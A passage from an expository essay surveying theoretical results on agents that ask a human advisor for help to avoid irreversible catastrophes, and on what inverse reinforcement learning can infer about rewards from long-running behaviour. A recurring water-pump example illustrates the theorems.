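$$20\,|A|^2\,\ln N\; t^{2/3}$$

For two actions and three hypotheses, the bound is 88t^{2/3}, which is larger than t until t reaches about 680,000 days, or nearly 1,900 years. The agent may need far fewer delegations in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a shorter planning scale.

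A reader explained in a comment on the essay why the agent's threshold uses the power 1/3. Suppose the threshold were 1/(βt^{1/x}). The agent acts alone on about t rounds and loses up to the threshold on each, for a total of t^{1−1/x}/β. It delegates on about t^{2/x} rounds and loses around 1/β on each through the advisor's mistakes, for a total of t^{2/x}/β. A higher threshold increases the first loss and a lower one increases the second. The two are equal at x = 3, where each is t^{2/3}/β. Both then vanish only if β grows faster than t^{2/3}, which explains the condition on the advisor.

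### An advisor who might fall in

Another reader objected that an advisor who makes random mistakes has some chance of entering a trap. An agent that relies on this advisor will also enter traps with positive probability, and its regret will grow in proportion to the length of the task.

Kosoy replied that the probability goes to zero as the planning scale grows, because the advisor becomes more careful when there is more to lose. The objection assumes one fixed policy and ever longer tasks, but her theorem lets both the agent and the advisor behave differently for each t. With t = 1,000 and β = 100, the owner has at most a 0.3 per cent chance of breaking the pump over a hundred delegations. With t = 8,000 and β = 400, the owner's chance of running the pump on any one delegated day is below one in 80 trillion.

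The reply is correct, but few people become that much more careful because a machine will be in service for longer. Suppose the owner runs the pump by accident on 3 days in 10,000, whatever the planning scale. Over 10,000 delegations, these slips have about a 26 per cent chance of breaking the pump. An owner who looked after it alone for a million days would almost certainly break it, so the agent still helps by delegating less, but it no longer gets close to optimal.

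The same discussion addressed why the agent should not always delegate. In Kosoy's example, one action is a trap, one wastes the round and one earns a reward of 1. The advisor almost never enters the trap but wastes nearly half the rounds. The agent delegates until it can see which action the advisor prefers, then takes that action every time. It earns nearly all of the available reward, about twice what the advisor gets. The theorem also holds if each delegation carries a fixed penalty.

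Kosoy admits that no real advisor knows the true environment. She points out that nobody can guarantee a good outcome if an action is fatal in one world and necessary in another, and nothing observable distinguishes the two worlds beforehand. She proves that when the advisor only has beliefs about the environment, the agent does as well as possible by the standard of those beliefs. If the owner wrongly believes that running a pump destroys it, the agent will share the mistake.

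The essay also covers advisors who stop being reliable, for instance because someone manipulates or replaces them. The proof requires the advisor to avoid becoming unreliable as if the agent would then act as badly as possible. Kosoy calls this requirement much too strong, because by then the agent may know enough to notice the change or continue without the advisor.

### A merely sane advisor

Later in 2017, Kosoy weakened the condition on the advisor but assumed that the agent can see its rewards. In every state, a "sane" advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes an optimal action with probability at least some ε > 0. If no action can do lasting damage, even an advisor who chooses at random is sane.

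In one respect this is stricter than before. The earlier advisor could run the pump very rarely, while the sane one must never run it if it might break. The strictness gives the agent a simple test for safety: any action that the advisor might take is safe. In the 2019 paper, Kosoy builds an algorithm on this test:

1. Divide time into intervals and, at the start of each, draw one hypothesis at random according to the agent's current beliefs.
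2. Follow the optimal policy for that hypothesis until the interval ends.
3. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that the agent has not discarded. If not, delegate.

The agent also learns from what the advisor does not do. If running the pump were optimal, a sane advisor with ε = 0.05 would run it on at least 5 per cent of delegated days. After 90 delegated days without a run, the hypothesis that running is optimal loses at least 99 per cent of its weight relative to one in which the owner always services the pump.

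If H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, the agent's total regret grows as H^{3/4} and the number of delegations as H^{1/4}. Ignoring constants, H = 10,000 gives a regret of about 1,000 and about ten delegations. The agent asks much less often than in the 2017 theorem because it needs the advisor only to learn which actions are safe, and it learns from the rewards which of those is best. But the constants are large. The regret bound grows faster than N^{3/2}, where N is the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses make the bound more than 30 times as large.

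The result covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and the designer has to choose γ before the agent starts. Kosoy also gave a counterexample showing that the sanity condition is too weak for arbitrary environments. An agent can press a, b or "commit". It earns nothing until it commits, and can then earn rewards for as many steps as it waited. The share of those steps that earn a reward equals the share of earlier presses that were a in one world, or b in the other. Each wrong press loses only one later reward, so a sane advisor may toss a coin between a and b every time and still commit at the right moment. The agent then cannot tell the worlds apart until it commits, when it can no longer change its presses.

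*New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, lists two extensions that the paper leaves out. In the first, under certain assumptions, nobody, including the advisor, can bring the agent into a state where its rewards or advice have been tampered with. In a separate variant, the agent can deal with catastrophes that the advisor could not handle alone. The ordinary sanity condition rules out such cases because it assumes the advisor avoids every catastrophe. It also assumes the advisor stays sane in states the agent has created, which is doubtful if the agent has built something the advisor does not understand.

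### Imitation without a reward

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop the reward. Their learner tries to make events unfold as they would have if the expert had acted throughout. They note that earlier guarantees for imitation all concern tasks that restart, such as driving when the agent gets a new car after every crash. Their example of a task that does not restart is a sales representative's email correspondence with clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client or simulate everything a client might need.

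The imitator has a collection of models of the expert. Each model gives the probability of every action after every possible history, so neither the environment nor the expert has to behave in the same way over time. At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Rank the models by their current probability.
2. Keep every model whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. This is the top set.
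3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it, and take the action with that probability.
4. Use whatever probability is left over to hand the choice to the expert.

Suppose the top set contains two models of the pump's owner. In one, the owner always services the pump. In the other, the owner services it on 90 per cent of days and runs it on the rest. The lowest probabilities across the two models are 0.9 for servicing and 0 for running, so the imitator services the pump with probability 0.9 and asks with probability 0.1. It never chooses to run the pump while the top set contains a model in which the owner would not run it.

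This limits the probability of any single action. If the top set includes the model that describes the real expert, the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to an action cannot exceed the expert's probability p. The imitator therefore takes the action with probability at most p, and the expert takes it after a query with probability θp, where θ is the chance of a query. The total is at most (1 + θ)p, which cannot exceed 2p. If the owner would run the pump by accident on one day in 10,000, the imitator and owner together would do so on at most two days in 10,000.

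### When the imitator stops asking

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true expert stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's initial probability. A small α therefore makes the imitator safer. It also makes it ask more often, because more models stay in the top set and they have more to disagree about. The theorem on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^{\,3}\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

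Since the sum of cubes is finite, the imitator must query less and less often, although it may never stop. By a standard inequality, the expected number of queries in T steps grows no faster than T^{2/3}, the same power as in Kosoy's first theorem.

They also bound the chance of events that take many steps, provided the environment reacts the same way whoever chose the action. A pump does, but a client who resents being handled by a machine does not. If an event is sufficiently unlikely when the expert acts, it is also unlikely when the imitator acts. The bound tightens very slowly, in proportion to a power of the logarithm of the expert's probability, but it applies however bad the event is.

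The toy test concerns a travel agency with three demanding clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the expert makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are 3^{12}, or 531,441, possible experts. A client leaves as soon as a recommendation lacks a feature that the client always wants, or if the recommendations so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences than under the client's own.

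With α = 10^{−14}, the imitator asked the expert about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client left in any run. Clients wanted a recommendation on only about 12,300 of those steps, so the expert made roughly 4 per cent of the decisions about what to recommend. With only 20 runs, the result is still consistent with a chance of up to 14 per cent of losing a client in each run.

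The theorem gives a very different figure for the same test. There are 17 actions, counting the option of doing nothing. If every model starts with the same probability, the bound on the sum of cubes is

$$17\times10^{42}\times(24\times531{,}441+12)\;\approx\;2\times10^{50}$$

The sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step, so the theorem places no useful limit on it in this test. The bound on unlikely events is similarly weak. Over 32,768 steps, it falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the expert is less than about e^{−6×10¹⁹}. Most of the excess comes from the factor 1/α³, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better proof could reduce it. They suggest letting the expert make every choice at first, which usually raises the probability of the true model before the imitator takes over.

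The test was also favourable because the real expert was one of the 531,441 models. Every theorem in the paper depends on this condition, called realizability. In principle the collection could contain every computer program, with shorter programs more probable, but a person who needs a long description would then have a tiny w, which would make the bound even larger. In practice, no model in the collection will match a person exactly. As evidence accumulates, the imitator may settle on a wrong model, find no disagreement in its top set and stop asking. Cohen and colleagues think the imitator is plausibly still safe if the closest model seldom causes the bad event, but they have not proved it. The designer also has to set α well below w without knowing w.

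### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with a measure of similarity. At each step, the agent sees an input x, described by n numbers, and can either act or ask the expert, called the mentor, what to do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that taking action a on input x avoids catastrophe at that step, so the product of all the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task. The agent never sees the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task minus its own.

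They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here π^m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and L limits how quickly advice for one input becomes less reliable for inputs farther from it. The assumption fails if, for example, a pump's readings are the same as yesterday's but a crack that no gauge detects has made it unsafe to run.

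This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would. Their proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. Each section has one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one, and an agent that learns which is which in one section learns nothing about the others.

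Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million random inputs and 1,000 queries, with L = 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query, and the agent can only guess in them. It makes around 450,000 wrong choices. Each carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but there are so many that the agent survives with probability e^{−11.25}, or about 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn. For example, the mentor might run the pump only when its temperature is below some fixed but unknown value. Plaut and colleagues require the class to have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how many different patterns of choices it can produce. With the VC dimension, the inputs must also not concentrate too heavily in any small region. The algorithm combines two kinds of query:

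1. At random moments, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every candidate rule that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate rule at random according to the weights and look at the action it proposes.
3. Find the most similar past input for which the mentor chose that action. If it is too far away, ask. If not, take the action.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk from each one. With one feature and a million steps, the algorithm queries at random on one step in ten and treats anything more than 0.0001 away as unfamiliar. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it makes around 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001L, for a total of about 0.01L over the whole task.

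In general, regret falls as T^{−1/(2n+1)} and the number of queries grows as T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}, again up to constants and logarithms. The number of features n matters a great deal:

| Features | Regret after a million steps | Share of steps with a query | Longer task needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% | 64 times |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% | about 1,000 times |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% | about 4 trillion times |

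An agent that describes a pump by ten readings would therefore keep asking on most days for longer than any pump lasts. Still, the guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies the similarity assumption, because the algorithm's actions never depend on the payoffs. The agent doesn't need to query rewards, and nobody has to specify them.

### From staying safe to doing well

An owner can avoid catastrophe by leaving a pump idle, but an idle pump does no useful work. Plaut, Zhu and Russell ended their paper with the open problem of whether an agent can also earn a high reward in an MDP that it cannot restart, with both its regret and its number of queries growing more slowly than the length of the task.

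Plaut and colleagues answered yes in 2025 for MDPs with infinitely many states, under comparable assumptions about similarity and learnable rules. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, with each following its own path from there. An agent that breaks the pump on the first day therefore falls another 0.8 behind on every later day. Under the scoring that Kosoy criticised, it would fall no further behind after the first day.

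The proof has three stages. The first modifies an ordinary online learning algorithm to learn only from the steps on which it asks, and the second adds the similarity check. In the third, Plaut and colleagues leave the algorithm unchanged and show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across this whole class of problems must also earn nearly as much as the mentor. They split the regret into a part due to the agent's actions and a part due to the states it reaches, and bound both. Avoiding catastrophe in a single MDP would not be enough to guarantee near-mentor reward, as the idle pump example shows.

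Total regret grows as T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}. With one feature this is T^{3/4}, the same power of the horizon as in Kosoy's 2019 result. With ten features it is T^{21/22}, so halving the average loss per step requires a task about four million times longer. Kosoy's bound does not have this dependence on n because her agent has a finite number of states and can eventually ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent never sees exactly the same state twice, and that Kosoy's method has to update probabilities over all its hypotheses, which is usually infeasible.

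They know of one other earlier method, by Maillard and colleagues in 2019, that used outside help to obtain a regret guarantee in environments with traps. Its bound depends on how much damage an irreversible action can do, and in the worst case both the regret and the amount of help grow in proportion to the length of the task.

### What the helper has to know and do

All these agents depend on someone who can recognise a dangerous action before anyone has taken it, but their other requirements differ. In the table, t, H and T all stand for the length of the task or planning horizon, and the last column omits constants and logarithms.

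| Result | What the helper must know or do | Does the agent see rewards? | Standard for the agent | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative inverse reinforcement learning, 2017 | know the environment and the reward, and make costly mistakes ever more rarely as t grows | no | optimal behaviour | t^{2/3} |
| Delegative reinforcement learning, 2019 | never enter a trap, and act optimally some of the time | yes | optimal behaviour | H^{1/4} |
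| Online imitation, 2022 | behave like one of the agent's models | no | the expert's behaviour | at most T^{2/3} |
| Avoiding catastrophe, 2024 | follow one fixed, learnable rule that carries over to similar situations | no | the mentor's chance of survival | T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} |
| Irreversible MDPs, 2025 | the same as in 2024 | no | the mentor's total reward | slower than T |

Only the two delegative agents can do better than the person who helps them, and only because that person sometimes takes the best action. The other three inherit the helper's habits. Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the expert is competent, so an agent that imitates a careless expert will be about as careless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

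The helper also has to stay available, because none of these results guarantees a date after which the agent will stop asking questions. A pump might run for eleven years without a query and then show an unfamiliar reading that the agent needs to ask about before it acts. By then, the owner may have retired or changed their mind. Cohen and colleagues allow the expert to change over time if one of the models describes the change, but Plaut and colleagues require the mentor to follow the same rule throughout.

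An agent that infers the reward could ask fewer questions when something changes. Suppose the owner buys a new pump, and the agent knows that running it cannot break it. An agent that only copies the owner would have to ask what to do with the new pump. Kosoy's 2017 agent could work out the answer if the owner's earlier choices had shown how much running a pump is worth. If the owner serviced the old pump every day, those choices don't show this, and Kosoy's agent would have to ask too.

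## What unending behaviour reveals about the reward, from 2017

Kosoy's agent has to ask about the new pump because years of servicing the old one reveal little about the reward for running. A longer record might not help. Several groups have worked out what an observer could infer from unlimited data, which depends mostly on how far ahead the expert looks, whether the observer knows how far, and whether the task ever changes.

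### Short records of long plans

Real records of behaviour are usually limited. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) note that internet services hold short snapshots of very many people but seldom follow one person for years. Suppose an observer watches 1,000 pump owners for a day each, and 900 service the pump while 100 run it. Every owner may run the pump one day in ten, or 100 owners may run it every day while the others always service it. The snapshots fit both explanations, which imply different rewards. Long records also have systematic gaps. A website might log a student reading course notes on most days, but not the exam or job the student was working towards.

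Even a complete record can mislead an observer who looks only for accurate predictions. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly, while a model with the right goal but a small mistake about how people pursue it may do worse. The pump's owner has no equivalent of day 100, because the point of servicing is to prevent a breakdown that never happens.

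Steinhardt and Evans also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last one. The observer assumed that Alice acts optimally apart from some random noise. An optimal agent would do the work at once or never, so after six days of delay the observer was very confident that finishing was worth less to her than the effort. When she did finish, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the observer now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second observer that allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present never became confident that finishing wasn't worth the effort to her. A continuing task has no deadline to correct the first observer's mistake.

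### How much avoiding a trap reveals

Suppose an observer has watched the owner service the pump for as long as anyone could wish, and knows that running breaks it one time in ten. Let servicing earn S, running earn R and a broken pump earn nothing. Servicing forever is worth S/(1 − γ). Running once and servicing from then on is worth R plus 0.9γ × S/(1 − γ). The owner's behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when

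$$S \;\ge\; \frac{1-\gamma}{1-0.9\gamma}\,R$$

The fraction is 0.91 at γ = 0.5, 0.53 at γ = 0.9 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99. An owner with γ = 0.5 would start running the pump if the reward for running were just 10 per cent higher than the reward for servicing, so we can infer quite a lot about the two rewards from seeing this owner service it. An owner with γ = 0.99 would go on servicing even if the reward for running were nearly eleven times as large.

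The more an expert cares about the far future, the less we can learn about everyday rewards from seeing the expert avoid a trap. An expert who falls into a trap loses all the reward that would have followed, so a patient expert will give up almost any immediate reward to avoid one. This is awkward because most people would choose to learn from patient experts in a task that runs for decades.

### A loan that the agent has to repay

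Some of the remaining ambiguity has a simple form. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that a designer can change a reward in a particular way without changing the optimal policies of any MDP. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward by

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later, which has the same discounted value. Over T steps the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In an endless task the first term shrinks to zero and the second depends only on the start state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount.

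If the task can end, the agent may keep extra reward from shaping that later penalties would otherwise cancel. Let Φ be 0 for a working pump and 10 for a broken one, with γ = 0.9. With this shaping, running earns an extra 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 on average, or 1.9 in all. A broken pump earns −1 at every step, which exactly cancels the extra reward from the breakdown, so always running is still worth 5.26. But if a breakdown ends the episode, the agent avoids those penalties, and always running is worth 1.9/0.19 = 10, compared with 8 for servicing. To be safe, the potential has to be zero at every terminal state. Subtracting 0.9 from every reward, which earlier made it optimal to run the pump until it broke, is the same mistake, because it amounts to shaping with a potential of 9 everywhere, including the end.

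### Everything that one environment can reveal

An owner who always services the pump gives the observer a single inequality. An owner who sometimes runs it gives more, because the frequency of each choice carries information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study the noisy experts that maximum causal entropy methods assume, who choose better actions more often. They take the noise level, the dynamics and the discount factor as known, and suppose that the observer has learned the exact probability π(a|s) of every action in every state. With the noise level set to 1, they prove that for any function v of the state there is exactly one reward that produces this behaviour and has v as its value function:

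$$R(s,a)=\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

The observer can choose v freely, so a task with n states leaves n numbers undetermined. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With k actions there are nk rewards, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers.

Suppose an owner with γ = 0.9 services a working pump on 70 per cent of days and runs it on the rest, and the observer knows that a broken pump is worth nothing. Let V be the unknown value of a working pump, including the bonus for randomness in these models. The reward is then ln 0.7 + 0.1V for servicing and ln 0.3 + 0.19V for running. With V = 5, the rewards are 0.14 for servicing and −0.25 for running. With V = 11.5 they are 0.79 and 0.98, and with V = 20 they are 1.64 and 2.60. All three pairs of rewards predict that the owner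 services the pump on 70 per cent of days.

This ambiguity does no harm as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, draw on earlier results to show that the rewards that remain possible after observing this kind of expert all rank every policy in the same order. They differ only by potential shaping and by changes that don't affect the expected reward of each action. A learner who will look after the same pump, with the same discount factor, therefore knows enough. The differences matter when the owner buys a pump that cannot break. The learner would prefer to service the new pump if V = 5, and to run it under the other two values.

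Assuming more about the reward can also narrow it down. If the reward depends only on the state, servicing and running must earn the same, so V must be 9.4 and the reward of a working pump must be 0.58. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for when this assumption leaves only a constant unknown. They also correct the condition that Fu and colleagues gave for their adversarial method, AIRL. The earlier condition doesn't state clearly what role the actions play, and on some readings it would cover a task with a single action, where watching the expert reveals nothing. For the pump, the state-only assumption gives a definite but wrong answer, because running and servicing earn different rewards.

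### A second owner, or a second pump

Cao and colleagues then show how to determine v. This is difficult because an expert's behaviour depends on both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the state it leads to. A second expert with the same reward but a different discount factor weights the two differently, which is enough to separate them.

Suppose a second owner has γ = 0.5 and services the pump on 49 per cent of days. If W is the value this owner attaches to a working pump, servicing earns ln 0.49 + 0.5W and running earns ln 0.51 + 0.55W. Both owners have the same rewards, so

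$$\ln 0.7+0.1V=\ln 0.49+0.5W,\qquad \ln 0.3+0.19V=\ln 0.51+0.55W$$

The solution is V ≈ 11.5 and W ≈ 3.0, which gives rewards of 0.80 for servicing and 0.99 for running. The true rewards were 0.8 and 1, and the small error comes from rounding the percentages.

A second pump with a different chance of breaking would also work. In general, the two settings must differ enough that the only potentials consistent with both are constants. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same shaped reward. When the settings meet the condition, the observer learns the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh, who assumed a perfectly optimal expert, also had to leave the scale undetermined.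 Here the known noise level determines the scale, because an expert who cares more about the rewards makes fewer mistakes.

Meeting the condition does not ensure that the rewards can be estimated precisely. Pumps that break 10 and 11 per cent of the time satisfy it, but a small error in the observed frequencies would produce a large error in the rewards. Cao and colleagues measure this sensitivity by how close the system of equations comes to having extra solutions.

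Traps undermine the argument at an earlier step, the estimate of the expert's policy. Cao and colleagues make this estimate by counting choices in one long trajectory, and the counts converge only if the expert keeps returning to every state. That holds when every state is reachable from every other, but a broken pump stays broken. Each run has a one in ten chance of breaking the pump, so the observer sees ten runs on average before the record stops being useful. A more careful owner spreads those runs over a longer period but doesn't add to them. Unlimited observation of a single pump therefore gives unlimited data only on the choice the owner makes when nothing goes wrong.

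### What a deadline adds

A known deadline can replace the second environment. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) proved this for tasks with a fixed number of steps, deterministic outcomes and a reward function that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes and to any known reward at the end.

The pump example shows why this works. With one step left, the owner's choice reflects only the immediate rewards. If running the pump earns 0.2 more than servicing it, a noisy owner services it 45.0 per cent of the time. With two steps left and γ = 0.9, the figure rises to 48.6 per cent, because a working pump will have value at the next step. The observer can calculate that value, about 1.6, from the change in the odds, and then work backwards to rewards of 0.8 for servicing and 1 for running, using only the last two steps.

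Not every task allows this. The expert must be able to reach every state at a common time, and different sequences of actions must divide the time between states in sufficiently different ways. A pump that always alternates between a day shift and a night shift does not meet these conditions. At γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1.11 from every night-time reward does not affect the owner's behaviour, because the two changes cancel after discounting, whatever the owner does. Loops of different lengths remove the problem. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, the expert can return to the start in either two or three steps, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to identify the reward.

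Estimating the value of a working pump to within about 10 per cent from the last two steps takes roughly 40,000 episodes, each starting with a working pump. Each episode provides only one choice with two steps left and one with a single step left, and the frequencies to be compared are close, at 48.6 and 45.0 per cent. An endless task supplies every observation under the same conditions, so one long run is enough to estimate the policy, but it lacks the variation needed to separate present rewards from future ones.

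### The wrong discount factor

All of these calculations use the expert's discount factor, which an observer rarely knows. Rust had to fix Zurcher's in advance. Suppose the observer knows that servicing earns 0.8 and a broken pump earns nothing, and wants to find the reward for running. The answer depends heavily on the discount factor that the observer assumes:

| Assumed discount factor | Owner who always services: highest reward for running that fits | Noisy owner who services on 70% of days: inferred reward for running |
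|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 (correct) | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 8.72 | 11.40 |

An observer who assumes 0.5 rules out the true reward of 1 after watching the careful owner. With the noisy owner, every row of the table reproduces the 70 per cent exactly, so a longer record of the same pump would not reveal the error. The error would appear only later, on a pump that cannot break, where a learner that had assumed 0.5 or 0.8 would prefer servicing to running, although running is better.

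Skalse and Abate had already proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that none of the three standard models of an expert is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. These models are the perfectly optimal expert, the noisy expert of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the maximum causal entropy expert. The noisy model is the most robust to other errors, and the optimal model is robust to none. Skalse and Abate call the discount factor result quite surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and it is often hard to establish afterwards which one an expert used.

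That paper treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, so a tiny error counted the same as a large one. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate therefore measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure first removes shaping and scale, because multiplying every reward by a thousand would make a plain sum of the differences enormous without changing any decision. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the expert can lead to very large errors in the reward.

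The observer also cannot easily learn the model of the expert from the same record. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simple explanations is not enough to separate what a person wants from how the person decides.

### People who change their minds

People may not have a discount factor at all. Many behavioural experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. This weight falls quickly at first and then very slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the consequences with a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits afterwards. With k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and benefit is initially worth −1 −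 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

A resolute person handles this conflict by sticking to the original plan and exercising. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees going home and never buys the membership. Only exponential discounting, which applies a constant factor γ per step, avoids such reversals in every task. An observer who assumed exponential discounting and watched the naive person would conclude that buying a membership is enjoyable in itself.

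For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated persons, Skalse and Abate describe exactly which rewards fit the behaviour. The set of these rewards has the same structure as potential shaping but no simple formula, and an observer has to compute it backwards from the end of the episode. Their other main result concerns a learner that discounts differently from the person it watched, giving the next step a different weight relative to the present. In almost any episodic task, every reward then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the learner. The gym customer gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so a learner with γ = 0.9 faces this problem. A learner therefore cannot in general infer a short-sighted person's reward from their behaviour and pursue it far-sightedly on their behalf.

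These theorems require episodes with a fixed maximum length. Hyperbolic discounting is the model of discounting that fits people best, but its weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity. An owner who discounts this way would put an infinite value both on servicing the pump forever and on running it once and then servicing it if it survives, so the two totals can't be compared. Skalse and Abate note that for this reason their results cannot extend to endless tasks in general.

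### Doing without the discount factor

One response is to remove the discount factor. Under the average-reward criterion, the expert maximises the reward per step over the long run, as Rust suspected Zurcher might be doing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm for this case that learns from samples of an expert's states and actions. It alternates between improving a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to fit the expert. It takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach an accuracy of ε.

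This suits a process that keeps returning to the same states, such as the wear and replacement of bus engines, but not the pump. Always servicing the pump earns an average of 0.8 a day. Running it once and servicing it afterwards averages 0.72, however much that one run earns, because a single reward doesn't change an average over infinitely many days. An owner who maximises the average would therefore refuse to run the pump even for a reward of a million. The fraction in the earlier inequality is then zero, so the owner's caution places no limit on the reward for running.

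Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go the other way and deliberately use a discount factor below the expert's. Their reason is overfitting. A learner that looks far ahead can explain a few observations in many ways, including ways that go badly wrong in states it has not seen. If γ₀ is the true discount factor, γ̂ the one used in learning, N the number of observed choices and R_max the largest possible reward, they bound the value that the learner loses by

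$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}}\;+\;\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |S| is the number of states and |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal at that discount factor. Lowering γ̂ reduces the first term, which comes from having little data, and increases the second, which comes from planning over too short a horizon. Somewhere in between, the sum is smallest.

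The formula is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for predicting the loss. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90R_max, while the most any policy can lose is 100R_max. Xu and colleagues put the number of policies at one when γ̂ = 0, but this holds only if every candidate reward has the same best immediate action in each state. A learner free to choose any reward can reproduce any policy at γ̂ = 0 by rewarding whatever the expert did.

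Their experiments support the basic idea more directly. They ran Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum entropy learning on four kinds of grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99, and counted the states in which the learner chose a different action from the expert. The best discount factor was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. To choose a factor without knowing the expert's full policy, they held out 20 per cent of the data, tried 20 factors on the rest and kept the one that best predicted the held-out choices. The resulting factor did almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and clearly better than the true factor.

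All the tasks were ergodic, meaning the agent could get from any state to any other, and the score measured agreement with the expert in the same environment. For a pump that the owner always services, every discount factor predicts the held-out days perfectly, so this procedure cannot choose between them. A short horizon can also produce the right actions from the wrong reward, as the table of assumed discount factors shows.

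Liu and Zhu (2024) address a more practical obstacle in *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Most methods need at least one complete trajectory before they learn anything, and a task that never ends doesn't provide one. Their method updates the reward and the policy after each new observed action, with a penalty that keeps the reward close to a starting point. Regret measures how much worse the sequence of learned rewards explains the expert's actions than the best fixed reward in hindsight. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this regret grows only as log T over T steps. For more general rewards, they bound a weaker, local form of regret, which grows roughly as √T log T. A learner could use such a method from a pump's first day of operation, but it would soon predict another day of servicing with near certainty and then learn almost nothing from each new day.

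### Learning from careless owners

Owners who run their pumps could supply the missing information about running, but they are making a mistake, so methods that assume an optimal expert would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead require a limit on how far each expert falls short of the best policy. They keep only the rewards under which every expert's shortfall stays within the limit. These conditions are linear, so a linear programme can check them, given the dynamics and each expert's occupancy.

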